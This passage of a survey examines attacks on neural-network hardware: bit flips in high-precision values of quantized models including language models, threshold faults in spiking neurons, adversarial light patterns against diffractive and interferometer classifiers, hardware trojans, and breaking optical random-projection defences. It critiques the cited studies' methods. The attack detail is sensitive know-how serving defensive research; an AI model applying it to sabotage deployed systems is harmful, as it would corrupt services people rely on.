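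The lowest flip count for a binarized network comes from *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), whose attack flips only sign bits. On a binarized ResNet-18, the paper's measure of damage was 12.9% after two flips, 60.7% after three and 96.5% after ten. Ten one-bit weights seem too few to do this, since BinaryNet needed hundreds of flips. The attack may have hit the first layer, which binarized ResNets usually keep in floating point, where a single weight can be very large.

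### Values that stay at high precision

Quantized networks keep some numbers at high precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that these numbers account for most of the networks' vulnerability to bit flips. In image classifiers they are mainly the biases, the constants added to each channel's sum, which 8-bit networks usually store as 32-bit integers. In language models they are mainly the weights of the normalization layers.

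A bias is a whole number multiplied by a small scale s, so flipping bit k changes it by s · 2ᵏ. If s is 0.0001, a bias of 0.1 is stored as 1,000, and flipping bit 30 changes the bias by about 107,000. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight with a scale of 0.01 changes the weight by at most 1.28. The channel adds the damaged bias to its sum for every input, so its output stays at one end of its range whatever the image shows.

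Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in six image and speech classifiers and measured the squared change in the logits. This change was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a typical bias tensor than for a typical 8-bit tensor. In ResNet-18, the median flip in the high-precision values lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in the 8-bit weights caused no loss.

Random tests rarely reveal this because the 8-bit values make up 90.3% to 99.8% of the classifiers' stored bits. If 0.5% of the bits are dangerous, ten random flips miss all of them 95% of the time. On five of the six classifiers, 64 random flips across all the bits hardly changed median accuracy. The sixth, a small speech network, has 9.7% of its bits in high-precision values, and random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs.

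The researchers then drew their random flips only from the high-precision values. This attacker knows the network's architecture but has no weights, gradients or data. They tested the six classifiers and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and counted a run as successful when the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. The success rate ranged from 81.5% to 100%, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips on any model. These figures assume that every chosen bit flips. In a test on a real computer, where flips landed less predictably, the median attack still brought all four language models to chance, while ResNet-50 kept 21.6% accuracy.

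This is why Abumandour and colleagues conclude that the protection attributed to quantization holds only for flips spread over all parameter bits. Bacellar and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a theoretical analysis, which identified the scale shared by all the weights of a quantized layer as a rare but potentially catastrophic target. In a layer of 10,000 8-bit weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, the scale and zero-point make up only 0.05% of the bits.

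Lower weight precision didn't prevent the attack. With 6-bit and 4-bit weights, it succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on two ResNets and in 96% on a language model. Abumandour and colleagues tested no binarized network, but many of those also have floating-point scale factors or normalization. Even a binarized network that only counts matches between inputs and weights has to store a threshold for each neuron, and a bit flip can change it. The neuron outputs +1 when at least D of its n inputs agree with their weights. If n is 784 and D is 400, stored in ten bits, flipping the top bit changes D to 912. At most 784 inputs can agree, so the neuron outputs −1 for every image.

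Many existing defences protect only the weights, or only the bits that a gradient search tends to choose. Clipping unusually large signals didn't reduce the new attack's success rate, because 8-bit networks already clip at almost the same limits. A second, smaller network that checked the answers flagged more than 96% of inputs after an attack on both networks, but running the damaged network again couldn't restore the right answer. Protecting the exposed values directly should add little overhead where they are few. If they hold 0.2% of the bits, two spare copies would add 0.4% to the model's size.

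### Thresholds and currents in spiking neurons

A spiking network stores weights in the same formats, so a single flip changes them by the same amounts. But the error reaches the next neuron only when a spike arrives over that connection, so flipping weights from neurons that fire often does more damage. Bacellar and colleagues' formulas account for this, because an input of zero contributes no error. In the VGG-11 mentioned earlier, whose neurons fired 7.58% of the times they could have, a typical flipped weight would take effect at about one time step in thirteen.

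The threshold and the leak are more exposed, because they act at every step. The neuron from the earlier examples keeps half its potential, has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.6 per step. These are its spike counts after a fault in the threshold, calculated from the neuron's equation and not measured on a chip:

| Threshold | Spikes in twelve steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0 |

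At a threshold of 1.2, the neuron stops firing because its potential approaches 1.2 but never reaches it. On a digital chip, a bit flip could shift the threshold much further. If the chip stores the threshold as 100 steps in eight bits, flipping the top bit raises it to 228. If a whole layer shares that stored threshold, the single flip could stop every neuron in the layer from firing. A flip in the leak factor can have the same result. If the memory holds 0.5 as 128/256, flipping the top bit sets it to zero. None of the neuron's potential then carries over to the next step, so it never exceeds 0.6.

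On an analogue chip, the threshold is a voltage and the input is a current, and a disturbed power supply could shift either. This neuron's spikes depend only on the ratio of input to threshold. Cutting the input from 0.6 to 0.5 stops it from spiking, as does raising the threshold to 1.2, but a fault that changed both in proportion would not affect its spikes. The effect on a real chip therefore depends on how differently the threshold and input circuits respond to the same change in supply. Such a fault would also affect many neurons at once, and a lower threshold would increase both the number of spikes and energy use.

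## Attacks on the light entering a diffractive network

A diffractive network applies no threshold to the light passing through it, so an attacker who can simulate the network can compute its true gradient and needs no surrogate. The light has both a brightness and a phase at each pixel, and changing either affects the detector readings. Only two papers appear to have tested attacks on the input to diffractive classifiers, and both used a single gradient step. They show that such networks can be fooled but give little indication of how well the networks would resist a stronger attack.

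### From the input light to the detectors

The light at input pixel m is a complex number xₘ = aₘ · exp(jφₘ), with amplitude aₘ and phase φₘ. If the sheets contain no nonlinear material, the light arriving at a point q on the detector plane is a weighted sum

u_q = M_q1 · x₁ + M_q2 · x₂ + … + M_qn · xₙ

where training fixes the complex weights M. The designers agreed in their *Response to Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"* that a whole stack of linear sheets reduces to "a single matrix operation" of this kind. Extra sheets still improve accuracy, because one sheet can't carry out every such operation. They don't complicate the attack, however, which needs only M.

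A detector measures energy, which is the squared size of the wave summed over its region:

I_k = sum of |u_q|² over the points q in region k

Doubling every amplitude quadruples every reading, and delaying every pixel equally changes none of them. Neither affects which detector is brightest, so the attacker has to change the pixels relative to one another. To see how much each pixel matters, define

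hₘ = exp(jφₘ) · sum of M_qm · u_q* over the points q in region k

where the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The slopes of the reading are then

2 · Re(hₘ) for the amplitude aₘ

−2 · aₘ · Im(hₘ) for the phase φₘ

The number hₘ measures the wave that one pixel sends to the detector relative to the total wave there. If the two waves are in step, brightening the pixel brightens the detector, while a tiny delay has no effect. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, only the delay changes the brightness at the detector. Because of the factor aₘ, changing the phase of a dark pixel has no effect, so a pure phase attack on MNIST digits could use only the 19% of pixels that aren't black.

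### Two pixels and two detectors

Suppose two pixels of amplitude 1 feed two detectors, one reading |x₁ + x₂|²/2 and the other |x₁ − x₂|²/2. The sum detector stands for the correct class. An attacker who changes only the second pixel gets these readings:

| Second pixel | Sum detector | Difference detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 0 |
| Amplitude 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Amplitude 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
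| Phase 60° | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Phase 90° | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 120° | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Amplitude 0.1, phase 180° | 0.405 | 0.605 |

An attacker cannot make the difference detector the brighter of the two by setting the pixel's amplitude between 0 and 1. Blocking the pixel completely only produces a tie. A phase shift of more than 90° changes the answer without removing any light.

A one-step attack on the phase would miss this. At a phase shift of φ, the readings are 1 + cos φ and 1 − cos φ, and both have a slope of zero at φ = 0, so FGSM leaves the light unchanged. A many-step attack with a random start easily avoids this problem. At a phase of 1°, for example, the difference detector's reading already has a slope of 0.017 per radian, so the attack keeps increasing the delay.

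The slope is zero because this example is symmetric. If the second pixel's path to the detectors added an extra 30° of delay, the difference detector would start with a slope of 0.5 and win once the attacker added more than 60°. The sheets of a trained network delay light by many different amounts, so most lit pixels should have a usable phase slope. But a network can still have directions in which the slope is zero even though a larger step changes the answer.

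### One-step attacks in simulation

Li and Yu (2021), in *Late Breaking Results*, attacked a simulated network with three layers of 200 × 200 pixels. They enlarged the MNIST digits to that size and encoded each pixel as a complex number, with its brightness as the real part and zero as the imaginary part. Their complex-valued version of FGSM has three modes. The amplitude attack adds ε times the sign of the gradient to the real part, the phase attack does the same to the imaginary part, and the complex attack changes both. They then clipped the real part to 0–1 and the imaginary part to 0–π, the working range of their spatial light modulator.

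The network classified 95.4% of clean digits correctly. Small perturbations reduced this to 20% or less, and at ε = 0.1 all three attack modes had already lowered accuracy by about 75 percentage points. The complex attack reduced accuracy the most and the phase attack the least. However, the complex attack can also move each pixel further at the same ε (up to 1.41ε), so this ranking doesn't compare perturbations of equal size.

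From an ε of about 0.25, accuracy under the complex attack began to rise again. The same happened above 0.3 with the amplitude attack and above 0.5 with the phase attack. At large values the network recovered much of its accuracy:

| ε | Phase attack | Amplitude attack | Complex attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 50.4% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 50.4% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 58.1% | 50.4% | 63.7% |

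Li and Yu attribute this to the limits on the input. With an ε of 1 or more, the amplitude attack sets each pixel to 1 where the gradient is positive and to 0 where it is negative, so increasing ε further does not change the image. Likewise, the imaginary part ends at 0 or π once ε exceeds π. With a quadratic detector, the gradient also changes steadily as the light changes, so a direction that was right for the original digit may be wrong long before the step ends.

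These accuracies can't be worst cases. Every image allowed at ε = 0.2 is also allowed at ε = 4, so the true robust accuracy at ε = 4 is at most 20%, and 63.7% is at least 43 points too high. The results for the three modes are inconsistent in the same way. At ε = 1, the complex attack left 60.8% accuracy and the phase attack left 28.0%, even though an attacker who may change both parts can choose to leave the real part unchanged.

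Even at small ε, the limits block part of the attack. The imaginary part starts at 0, its lower limit, so any step that would make it negative has no effect. With a true phase, the attacker could first delay the whole image by a quarter of a cycle, which changes no detector reading, and then adjust each pixel in either direction.

### An imaginary part is not a phase shift

Adding an imaginary part b to a pixel with real part a gives it an amplitude of √(a² + b²) and a phase of arctan(b/a). With b = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 1 gets an amplitude of 1.005 and a phase of 5.7°, which is close to a pure phase change. The same addition gives a black pixel an amplitude of 0.1, so it is no longer dark. At the upper limit of b = π, a bright pixel has an amplitude of 3.3 and almost eleven times its original energy, but its phase is only 72°.

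In the two-pixel example, such an attack never succeeds. Adding an imaginary part b to the second pixel gives readings of 2 + b²/2 and b²/2, so the sum detector always reads 2 higher. Changing both pixels doesn't help either, because the limit rules out negative imaginary parts. A true phase shift of 120° on one pixel does make the other detector read higher.

Li and Yu describe the second number as an imaginary part, but their program may have treated it as an angle. A range of 0 to π makes sense for an angle, and they call the result at large ε a "binarized" phase. If it was an angle, the attack changed only the phase and had no effect on black pixels. If it was an imaginary part, the attack also added light to the background, so its results don't show how vulnerable the network is to phase changes alone.

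The difference matters for the physical attack that Li and Yu propose, which is to cover the input with a transparent film of varying thickness. Such a film can delay light but can't create any, so it couldn't reproduce changes to a black background. It would also have to be very precise at each pixel, because for green light of 532 nanometres and a film with a refractive index of 1.5, a phase change of 0.1 radians takes about 17 nanometres of extra thickness. For the amplitude attack they suggest grey dots on the input image, but they tested neither the dots nor the film.

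### Attacks on a working optical system

A year later, Chen, Li and colleagues built a system they could attack in the laboratory, described in *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network* (2022). A 532-nanometre laser passes through four liquid-crystal light modulators. One displays the input image on 100 × 100 pixels, and the other three act as the trained layers. A camera then compares the light in three regions, one for each class.

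The modulators change amplitude and phase together, so the team measured each one's response at its 256 grey levels and trained the simulated network with those measurements. A network trained with the usual quick diffraction calculation produced a sharp spot in simulation but a random pattern on the camera. With a more accurate calculation, a three-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy both in simulation and on the optical bench. An attack computed on the simulation therefore had a good chance of working on the hardware.

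The system accepts only black-and-white images. A dark pixel has a field of 0.0316, because the modulator can't block all the light, and a bright one has a field of −1, because its light is half a cycle out of step. The attack computes the gradient once and flips background pixels from dark to bright according to the sign of its real part. It leaves the pixels of the original figure alone to keep the picture readable. The simulated accuracies on three-class tasks were:

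| Classes | No attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1, 2, 7 | 98% | 44% |
| Digits 0, 1, 2 | 98% | 63% |
| Digits 0, 3, 7 | 98% | 81% |
| Digits 0, 5, 9 | 97% | 77% |
| Digits 1, 5, 8 | 95% | 41% |
| Digits 3, 4, 5 | 93% | 49% |
| Digits 6, 7, 9 | 95% | 60% |
| Trousers, pullovers, sneakers | 97% | 72% |

The row for 6, 7 and 9 comes from *Bridging Light with Deep Learning* (2025), a dissertation by Yingjie Li, who worked on both studies. Guessing would score about 33% on each task.

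Chen and colleagues give no perturbation budget. Each flip changes a pixel fully from dark to bright, so the useful measure would be L0, the number of flipped pixels, which they don't report. Their rule doesn't limit this number. If the gradient were positive on half of a background of 8,000 pixels, the attack would light up 4,000 of them. They also don't compare the attack with the same number of bright pixels in random places, so part of the loss could come from clutter. Li writes the perturbation with a strength ε, but ε has no effect on a black-and-white image because each pixel either flips or stays the same.

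The attack's rule of flipping a pixel when the real part of the gradient is positive is also puzzling. With the encoding above, a flip lowers the field from 0.03 to −1, which to a first approximation would lower the loss. The rule would be correct if bright pixels had a phase of zero, as Li describes. If the simulation combined the rule with a field of −1, the attack changed pixels in the wrong direction, and a corrected one might do much more damage.

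### What the camera recorded

Li calls the drop from 98% to 44% an emulation result. Readers of the journal version, *Physics-Aware Machine Learning and Adversarial Attack*, could mistake it for a laboratory result, because the abstract mentions "experimental verification" of the attacks and the accuracies appear under a heading about an experimental demonstration. The optical measurements cover only individual images, and nobody has reported accuracy under attack for a whole test set on the hardware.

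In those measurements, an altered 1 sent most of its light to the region for 2, as the simulation had predicted. The attack also caused a 7 to be classified as a 2, but did not change the classification of a 2. The optical evidence is weaker for images of clothing. In simulation, the attack caused a sneaker to be classified as a pullover. In the optical experiment, the light was faint, and Chen and colleagues say that the brightest region did not always change, although the share of light in the sneaker region clearly fell. Li reports one pair of trousers that both the simulation and the optical system misclassified as a pullover.

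These examples show that an attack computed on a model of the light can work on real hardware, but they don't give a success rate. The attacker in this experiment controlled the modulator that displayed the image, and so could have displayed any picture. Someone standing in front of a camera would have to produce the same pattern of light from outside.

### Which class the errors fall into

Chen and colleagues also compared the diffractive network with a two-layer perceptron and a small convolutional network. They attacked all three with versions of FGSM and counted how often each network predicted each class. The perceptron tended to misclassify 1s and 7s as 2s, while the convolutional network tended to misclassify other digits as 1s. The diffractive network's errors followed a different pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that diffraction computes in a more complicated way than ordinary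 networks do.

This comparison shows which wrong classes the networks choose, not how often they err at a given attack budget, so it doesn't rank them by robustness. The difference in pattern is also weak evidence about optics, because networks of a single type can favour different wrong classes when training starts from different random weights, and the paper doesn't describe repeated training runs. The attack can only add light, which may also push a thin digit such as 1 towards fuller ones. The two accounts also give different image sizes, 260 × 260 pixels in the 2022 paper and 100 × 100 in the dissertation.

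Li also measured how far the diffractive network's correct answers lead the others, in simulations with all ten digits. Li lowered the winning softmax probability by a few percentage points, shared the difference among the other nine classes and checked whether the answer changed:

| Layers | Unchanged | Lowered by 1 point | By 3 points | By 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 39.8% | 0% | 0% |
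| 3 | 97.8% | 96.1% | 87.6% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.7% |

The single-layer network is almost as accurate as the others, but in most of its correct answers, the correct class is only slightly more probable than the next. These small margins could make it easier to fool, but an attacker has to change the probabilities through the input light, and the deeper networks may respond more strongly to the same change in light.

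### Phase attacks with many steps

Since then, no one appears to have published an iterative attack on a diffractive classifier, or to have trained such a classifier on adversarial examples. The closest work is on attacks against other systems that use complex numbers.

Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, studied electronic networks that process radar and magnetic resonance data. Their phase attack keeps every amplitude fixed. If an input value with amplitude a may move by at most ε in the complex plane, its phase may change by

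2 · arcsin(ε / 2a)

or freely if a is no more than ε/2. With ε = 0.1, a value of amplitude 1 can turn by 5.7° and one of amplitude 0.05 can turn all the way round. Reaching the 90° of the two-pixel example would take an ε of 1.41.

They also define the sign of a complex gradient differently from Li and Yu. They divide the gradient by its magnitude, which keeps its direction, whereas taking the signs of the real and imaginary parts separately always gives a diagonal step. For a gradient of 0.9 + 0.1j, the diagonal step raises the loss by 22% less than a step of equal length along the gradient.

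The phase attack did less damage than an unrestricted attack, which could also change amplitudes, when both took one step, but more when both took many. On the radar data, the iterative phase attacks reduced the networks' scores to zero at ε = 0.01 and above, while the unrestricted attacks did not do so at any strength tested. An unrestricted attack can also make any phase-only change, so the unrestricted attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. Eilers and colleagues suggest that fixing the amplitude makes the search easier. Their printed formula also limits the change relative to the latest step instead of the original input. If their program does the same, the iterative attacks may have exceeded ε.

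The comparison of complex-valued with real-valued networks used the unrestricted attacks. The complex-valued networks were more robust in three of four cases without adversarial training, but attacks that search more effectively for adversarial inputs could change this ranking.

*Unidirectional focusing of light using structured diffractive surfaces* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes an iterative attack on a diffractive device that isn't a classifier. The device's four sheets focus 98.7% of the light travelling forwards but let only about 0.4% of the light travelling backwards reach the target area. In simulation, an attacker raised this leak to about 88% by repeatedly adjusting the phase of the incoming backward wave, using readings from a detector in the target area. In an earlier test with tilted beams, up to 60% had leaked through at angles near 20°.

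As a defence, the team trained the sheets on backward beams from many angles. Forward efficiency fell slightly, to 97.2%, and much less leaked under the same attack. They stress that an outsider would need either a hidden detector inside or knowledge of the design to mount the attack. A classifier offers less of this protection because its detector readings are its output, so anyone who can see the output has the feedback the attack requires.

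### What a stronger attack could use

The quadratic detector should make that feedback unusually informative. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the light and records a detector's reading, then subtracts δ from the original light and records the reading again. The difference between the readings is exactly proportional to the slope, however large δ is. ZOO failed on quantized networks because rounding erased its tiny changes, but here the attacker could use changes large enough to stand out from the camera's noise. For an input of 100 × 100 pixels, measuring the slope for the real part of the light at every pixel would take 20,000 images, or less than six minutes on a display that shows 60 per second. The attacker would need to control the light's phase as well as its brightness, because subtracting light from a black pixel means adding light half a cycle out of step.

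A defender could use the same mathematics to obtain a certificate. A wrong class k wins when I_k exceeds the reading for the correct class, which is a single quadratic condition on the input light. Optimization methods can find the nearest point that satisfies one such condition, even though the condition isn't convex. Doing this for every wrong class and taking the smallest distance would give the smallest L2 change that can fool the simulated network. In the two-pixel example that distance is 1, the size of the change that blocks one pixel and produces a tie. Limits on amplitude or phase only reduce the attacker's options, so the certificate would still hold, though it might underestimate the change an attacker needs. Neither study of diffractive classifiers tried this.

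Work on robust diffractive networks has mostly dealt with disturbances other than adversarial attacks. *Metasurface-empowered freely-arrangeable multi-task diffractive neural networks with weighted training* (2025) tests displaced layers and random phase noise, and *Anti-interference diffractive deep neural networks for multi-object recognition* trains a network to recognize its target among other objects. Neither optimizes the disturbance against the network. Eilers and colleagues found that adversarial training of electronic networks with unrestricted attacks also gave some protection against phase-only attacks. The same training should be possible for a diffractive network, since its simulation already provides the gradient.

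## Optical chips, tampered components and optics as a defence

Many optical networks guide light along narrow channels, called waveguides, on a silicon chip instead of sending it through open space. Adjustable components on the chip set the weights, so an attacker can alter either the input light or the components.

### How interferometers multiply

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer has two waveguides leading in and two leading out. Inside, a coupler mixes the two beams, a phase shifter delays one of them by an angle θ, and another coupler mixes them again. Apart from a delay that both outputs share, the amplitudes that leave are

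out₁ = sin(θ/2) · in₁ + cos(θ/2) · in₂

out₂ = cos(θ/2) · in₁ − sin(θ/2) · in₂

The interferometer therefore multiplies two numbers by a 2 × 2 matrix, and θ sets the weights. Another phase shifter on one output adjusts that beam's delay before it reaches the next interferometer.

A mesh connects many interferometers so that every input can reach every output. With enough interferometers, the mesh can perform any mixing that conserves total power. Most weight matrices don't conserve power, so designers split them into a product U · Σ · V, in which U and V conserve power and Σ only rescales each channel. A 4 × 4 matrix takes 16 interferometers, with six each for U and V and four for Σ.

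### An attack on an interferometer classifier

Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, attacked the input of a classifier designed for such a mesh. They trained the classifier, a single 10 × 784 matrix, on 10,000 images. Because the matrix is far too large for a 4 × 4 mesh, they divided it into 490 blocks. The mesh takes on the settings for each block in turn, and the partial results add up to ten class scores. Accuracy on 10,000 test images was 91.3% for MNIST and 83.5% for Fashion-MNIST.

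To fool it, they looked for an altered image x′ that minimizes

y(correct class) − y(runner-up) + γ · Σ (x′ₘ − xₘ)²

where y is a class score and γ sets the penalty for changing the image. The printed formula has the two classes the wrong way round, which would strengthen the correct answer, but the text describes the version above. With γ = 2, the attack fooled the classifier on 84% of 200 correctly classified digits and 88% of 200 clothing images. When they tried to force each of the nine wrong answers in turn, success fell to 61.87% and 50%, even with a weaker penalty of γ = 1.

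Jiao and colleagues ran 300 steps of gradient descent, but a classifier this simple has an exact solution. If w and v are the weights of the correct class and the runner-up, the minimum is at

x′ₘ = xₘ + (vₘ − wₘ) / (2γ)

This reduces the correct class's lead by Σ(vₘ − wₘ)² / (2γ), and the attack succeeds if the lead was smaller than that. Halving γ doubles the reduction, so the share of digits that survived, 16%, depends more on the choice of γ than on the network. The smallest L2 change that produces a tie with the runner-up is the lead divided by √Σ(vₘ − wₘ)², so a defender could compute each image's exact margin. Jiao and colleagues report neither these margins nor the size of their perturbations.

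They also report no measurement on a chip. The attack uses only the matrix, so the same images would fool an electronic device with the same weights. A real chip would not compute exactly that matrix, and the difference can be large. Sved, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing*, fabricated a chip with a patterned silicon region in place of a mesh. The design classified MNIST digits with 97.8% accuracy in simulation, but the chip reached only 89% in the laboratory. As with the printed sheets of Lin and colleagues, an attack computed from the design might fail unless the attacker measured the chip first.

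### One phase error, and many

Suppose an interferometer has θ = 90°, so both weights are 0.707 and a beam entering one side splits equally. If heat or a manufacturing flaw adds 0.04 radians (about 2.3°) to θ, the weights become 0.721 and 0.693, and the beam splits 52 to 48.

In a mesh, such errors accumulate. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026) simulates a 10 × 10 mesh of 45 interferometers, with random phase errors that have a standard deviation of 0.04 radians and some heat leaking between neighbouring phase shifters. On a scale where 1 means the mesh computes exactly the intended matrix, it averaged 0.899 over 500 random matrices, and 0.920 after the researchers readjusted the phases. The complete simulated network, which contains several such parts, reached 94.49% accuracy on MNIST after similar tuning, compared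 with 97.45% for an ideal version.

As with changes to pixels, random errors partly cancel, but chosen ones can add up. Suppose a beam passes through ten interferometers in a row that should together split it equally, and each phase is off by 0.04 radians in either direction. If the directions are random, the split is typically about 56 to 44. If someone chooses the directions so that the errors add up, the split is 69 to 31, even though the individual errors are no larger.

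### Random devices and the worst device

Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, measured this difference for a simulated optical system. Their networks predict physical fields, such as the pressure in a heat exchanger, instead of classes. In four layers of each network, one lens separates the incoming pattern into spatial frequencies, a mask weights them, and another lens turns the result back into a pattern. Each of these layers has eight properties that may vary within a tolerance, including the position of the mask, the focus and the leakage between neighbouring pixels. A device is therefore described by 32 values, and it meets its specification if all of them are within tolerance.

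The team trained 120 networks, covering four prediction tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. For each network, they tested 1,000 devices drawn at random from the box, then searched the box for the device with the largest error. The search combined PGD on the device properties with several gradient-free methods. The team used 64 test samples to choose the device and the rest to compare errors.

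For all 120 networks, the search found a device with a larger error than any of the 1,000 random ones. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst random device, and 1.08 to 3.10 times (median 1.79) that of the worst among the first 200. Because the search had used 16,256 evaluations, the team gave random sampling the same number on 24 of the networks. The search's error was still 1.21 to 2.26 times as large as the worst from random sampling. Testing only random corners of the box, where every property is at one of its limits, came within 10% of the search's error on 8 of the 24.

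Roy and colleagues offer a rough explanation. Suppose D properties contribute equally to the error, each with a random value between −1 and 1. The worst device adds up all D contributions, while a random sum has a standard deviation of √(D/3), and the largest of N such sums is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The worst device's excess over the mean error is then larger than that of the worst random device by a factor of about

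√(3D / (2 ln N))

For 32 properties, the formula gives a ratio of 3.0 with 200 random devices and 2.6 with 1,000. Even a million would lower it only to about 1.9. The real error isn't a simple sum, and some measured ratios were larger than those from the formula.

Training changed the worst case considerably. These are the mean prediction errors for the heat exchanger:

| Training | Device exactly as designed | Worst of 200 random devices | Searched device |
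|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel errors only | 0.243% | 3.55% | 4.82% |
| Random devices from the box | 0.351% | 0.438% | 1.18% |
| The same, with further training | 0.329% | 0.414% | 1.13% |
| Further training on random and searched devices | 0.327% | 0.406% | 0.952% |

The last method, adversarial training applied to the device instead of the input, gave the lowest searched error for every task and seed. If tested only on random devices, it would seem hardly better than further training on random devices.

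For many networks trained on random devices, the worst device the search found had a well-aligned mask and unusually little leakage between pixels. A manufacturer who tests only badly aligned devices could therefore miss the worst one. The networks may have adapted to the blur present in training, though the experiments don't establish this.

A device found by search gives only a lower bound on the worst error, and no useful upper bound is available. Roy and colleagues computed an upper bound for two networks. When they shrank all tolerances to 0.5% of their full size or less, the bound was within 9% of the largest error found, but at the full tolerances it was at least about 600 million times too large.

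The tolerances are representative values, not measurements of a real product, and nobody has built the device. In the main comparison, the small random errors in individual pixels stayed fixed. When the team redrew them, the searched settings still did worse than 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 networks. The study concerns lenses and numerical predictions, so its ratios can't be used to predict how many images an interferometer mesh would misclassify. But someone who could influence how a device is built or aligned could presumably use the same search, and the resulting device would pass an inspection of its individual tolerances.

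### Trojans and heating

An attacker who ignores the tolerances can do more damage. A hardware trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip during design or manufacture, and it may stay inactive until later. Chips that use microring resonators offer many targets. A microring is a tiny loop of waveguide that interacts strongly with light of one wavelength, and the chip sets a weight by tuning the ring to let more or less of that light pass. Heat changes the weight by shifting the wavelength the ring responds to.

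Afifi, Thakkar and Pasricha (2024), in *SafeLight*, studied trojans that affect the microrings of an accelerator for convolutional networks. With 10% of the rings compromised, the largest drop in accuracy ranged from 7.49% to 80.46% depending on the network, so results from one network don't represent the risk to others. They say their best countermeasures effectively recover the lost accuracy.

Attackers can also interfere with the chip from outside. *PrometheusFree* (2024) addresses faults that an attacker causes with a laser and how to detect them while the network is running. Nikdast (2023) points to the places where the chip converts signals between electronics and light, which create vulnerabilities that protections for purely electronic systems can't fully address.

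Optical chips usually load their weights from electronic memory, so they are also vulnerable to the bit flips described earlier. In *The Unlikely Hero*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025) protect the most sensitive weights with a code in which every bit counts for one step, so no single flip can change a weight by half its range. They also lock damaged weights after an attack. Together, the two measures kept accuracy close to normal with less than 3% extra memory.

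### A secret projection made of light

Optics could also protect a network, if it performs a calculation that the attacker can't reproduce. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, tested this with a device from LightOn, the company where most of them worked. The device shines a pattern of zeros and ones, x, through a material that scatters light randomly, and a camera records the brightness

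y = |Ux|²

where U is a large matrix of random complex numbers. The material fixes U, but nobody needs to know its entries, and no computer stores them. Even an attacker who takes over the host computer therefore can't simply read them out.

The team put this device near the end of an otherwise electronic VGG-16. Ordinary layers extract features from the image, a sign function turns them into bits, the device projects the bits optically, and a last electronic layer picks the class. Backpropagation can't pass through the device because its matrix is unknown, so to train the layers below it, the team multiplied the error at the output by a different, fixed random matrix and used the result in place of the gradient. This method, called direct feedback alignment, works because the network's weights gradually adapt to the substitute signal.

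Under white-box PGD, this network's accuracy was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than that of a plain VGG-16, with no loss of clean accuracy. Because the matrix U was unknown, the attackers either used the substitute signal from training or replaced the sign function with a smooth curve and U with another random matrix. Neither attack worked well, but the replacement matrix was unrelated to U. The approach of Athalye and colleagues needs a replacement that resembles the original, so these results show how the defence performs against an attacker who hasn't tried to measure U.

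In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) added the same kind of projection to nine networks already made robust by other means. They replaced only the final classifier and retrained it for about ten minutes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack improved for all nine, and clean accuracy fell noticeably for only one. The attacks again used an unrelated random matrix, and much of the gain disappeared when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew U.

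### Measuring the projection

An attacker who can send chosen patterns to the device can estimate U from the brightness readings. For a matrix with about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, Cappelli and colleagues put the time at 72 minutes for a relative error of 32%, and 19 hours for 8%. But the white-box tests used only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. The time grows in proportion to M · N · log N for N inputs and M outputs, so at that size the same method should take about 12 seconds for 32% error and three minutes for 8%, if nothing else slows it down. The defender can replace U, for example by changing the wavelength of the light, but must retrain the classifier each time.

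*ROPUST* also tests an attacker who partly knows U, by mixing the true matrix with a random one. Robustness collapsed suddenly once the mixture contained enough of the true matrix. A leading estimation method didn't recover enough of U to cause this collapse, because it finds a matrix that reproduces the brightness readings but may differ from U. Cappelli and colleagues consider this a significant limitation for attackers.

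An attacker who can't recover U exactly may still be able to compute the correct slopes. Suppose one row of U is (1, 1) and the attacker's estimate is (j, j), where j is the imaginary unit. Both rows give the brightness |x₁ + x₂|² for every input, so the attacker can't tell them apart from brightness readings. At x = (1, 1), the slope for x₁ is 4 under either row, provided the attacker uses the same row to compute both the wave and its slope. Combining the true wave with the estimated row gives a slope of 0. *ROPUST* describes using the estimate only to replace U's transpose in the backward pass, which could cause this mismatch. An attack that used the estimate consistently might do much better, but the paper doesn't report one.

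Results from analogue electronics are a reason for caution about optical defences. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes earlier tests on chips that compute with arrays of adjustable resistances. The chips' imperfections gave an undefended network substantial robustness against attackers who were unaware of the hardware, but much of that robustness disappeared when attackers could use the hardware to prepare the attack.

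### Attacks that need only the output

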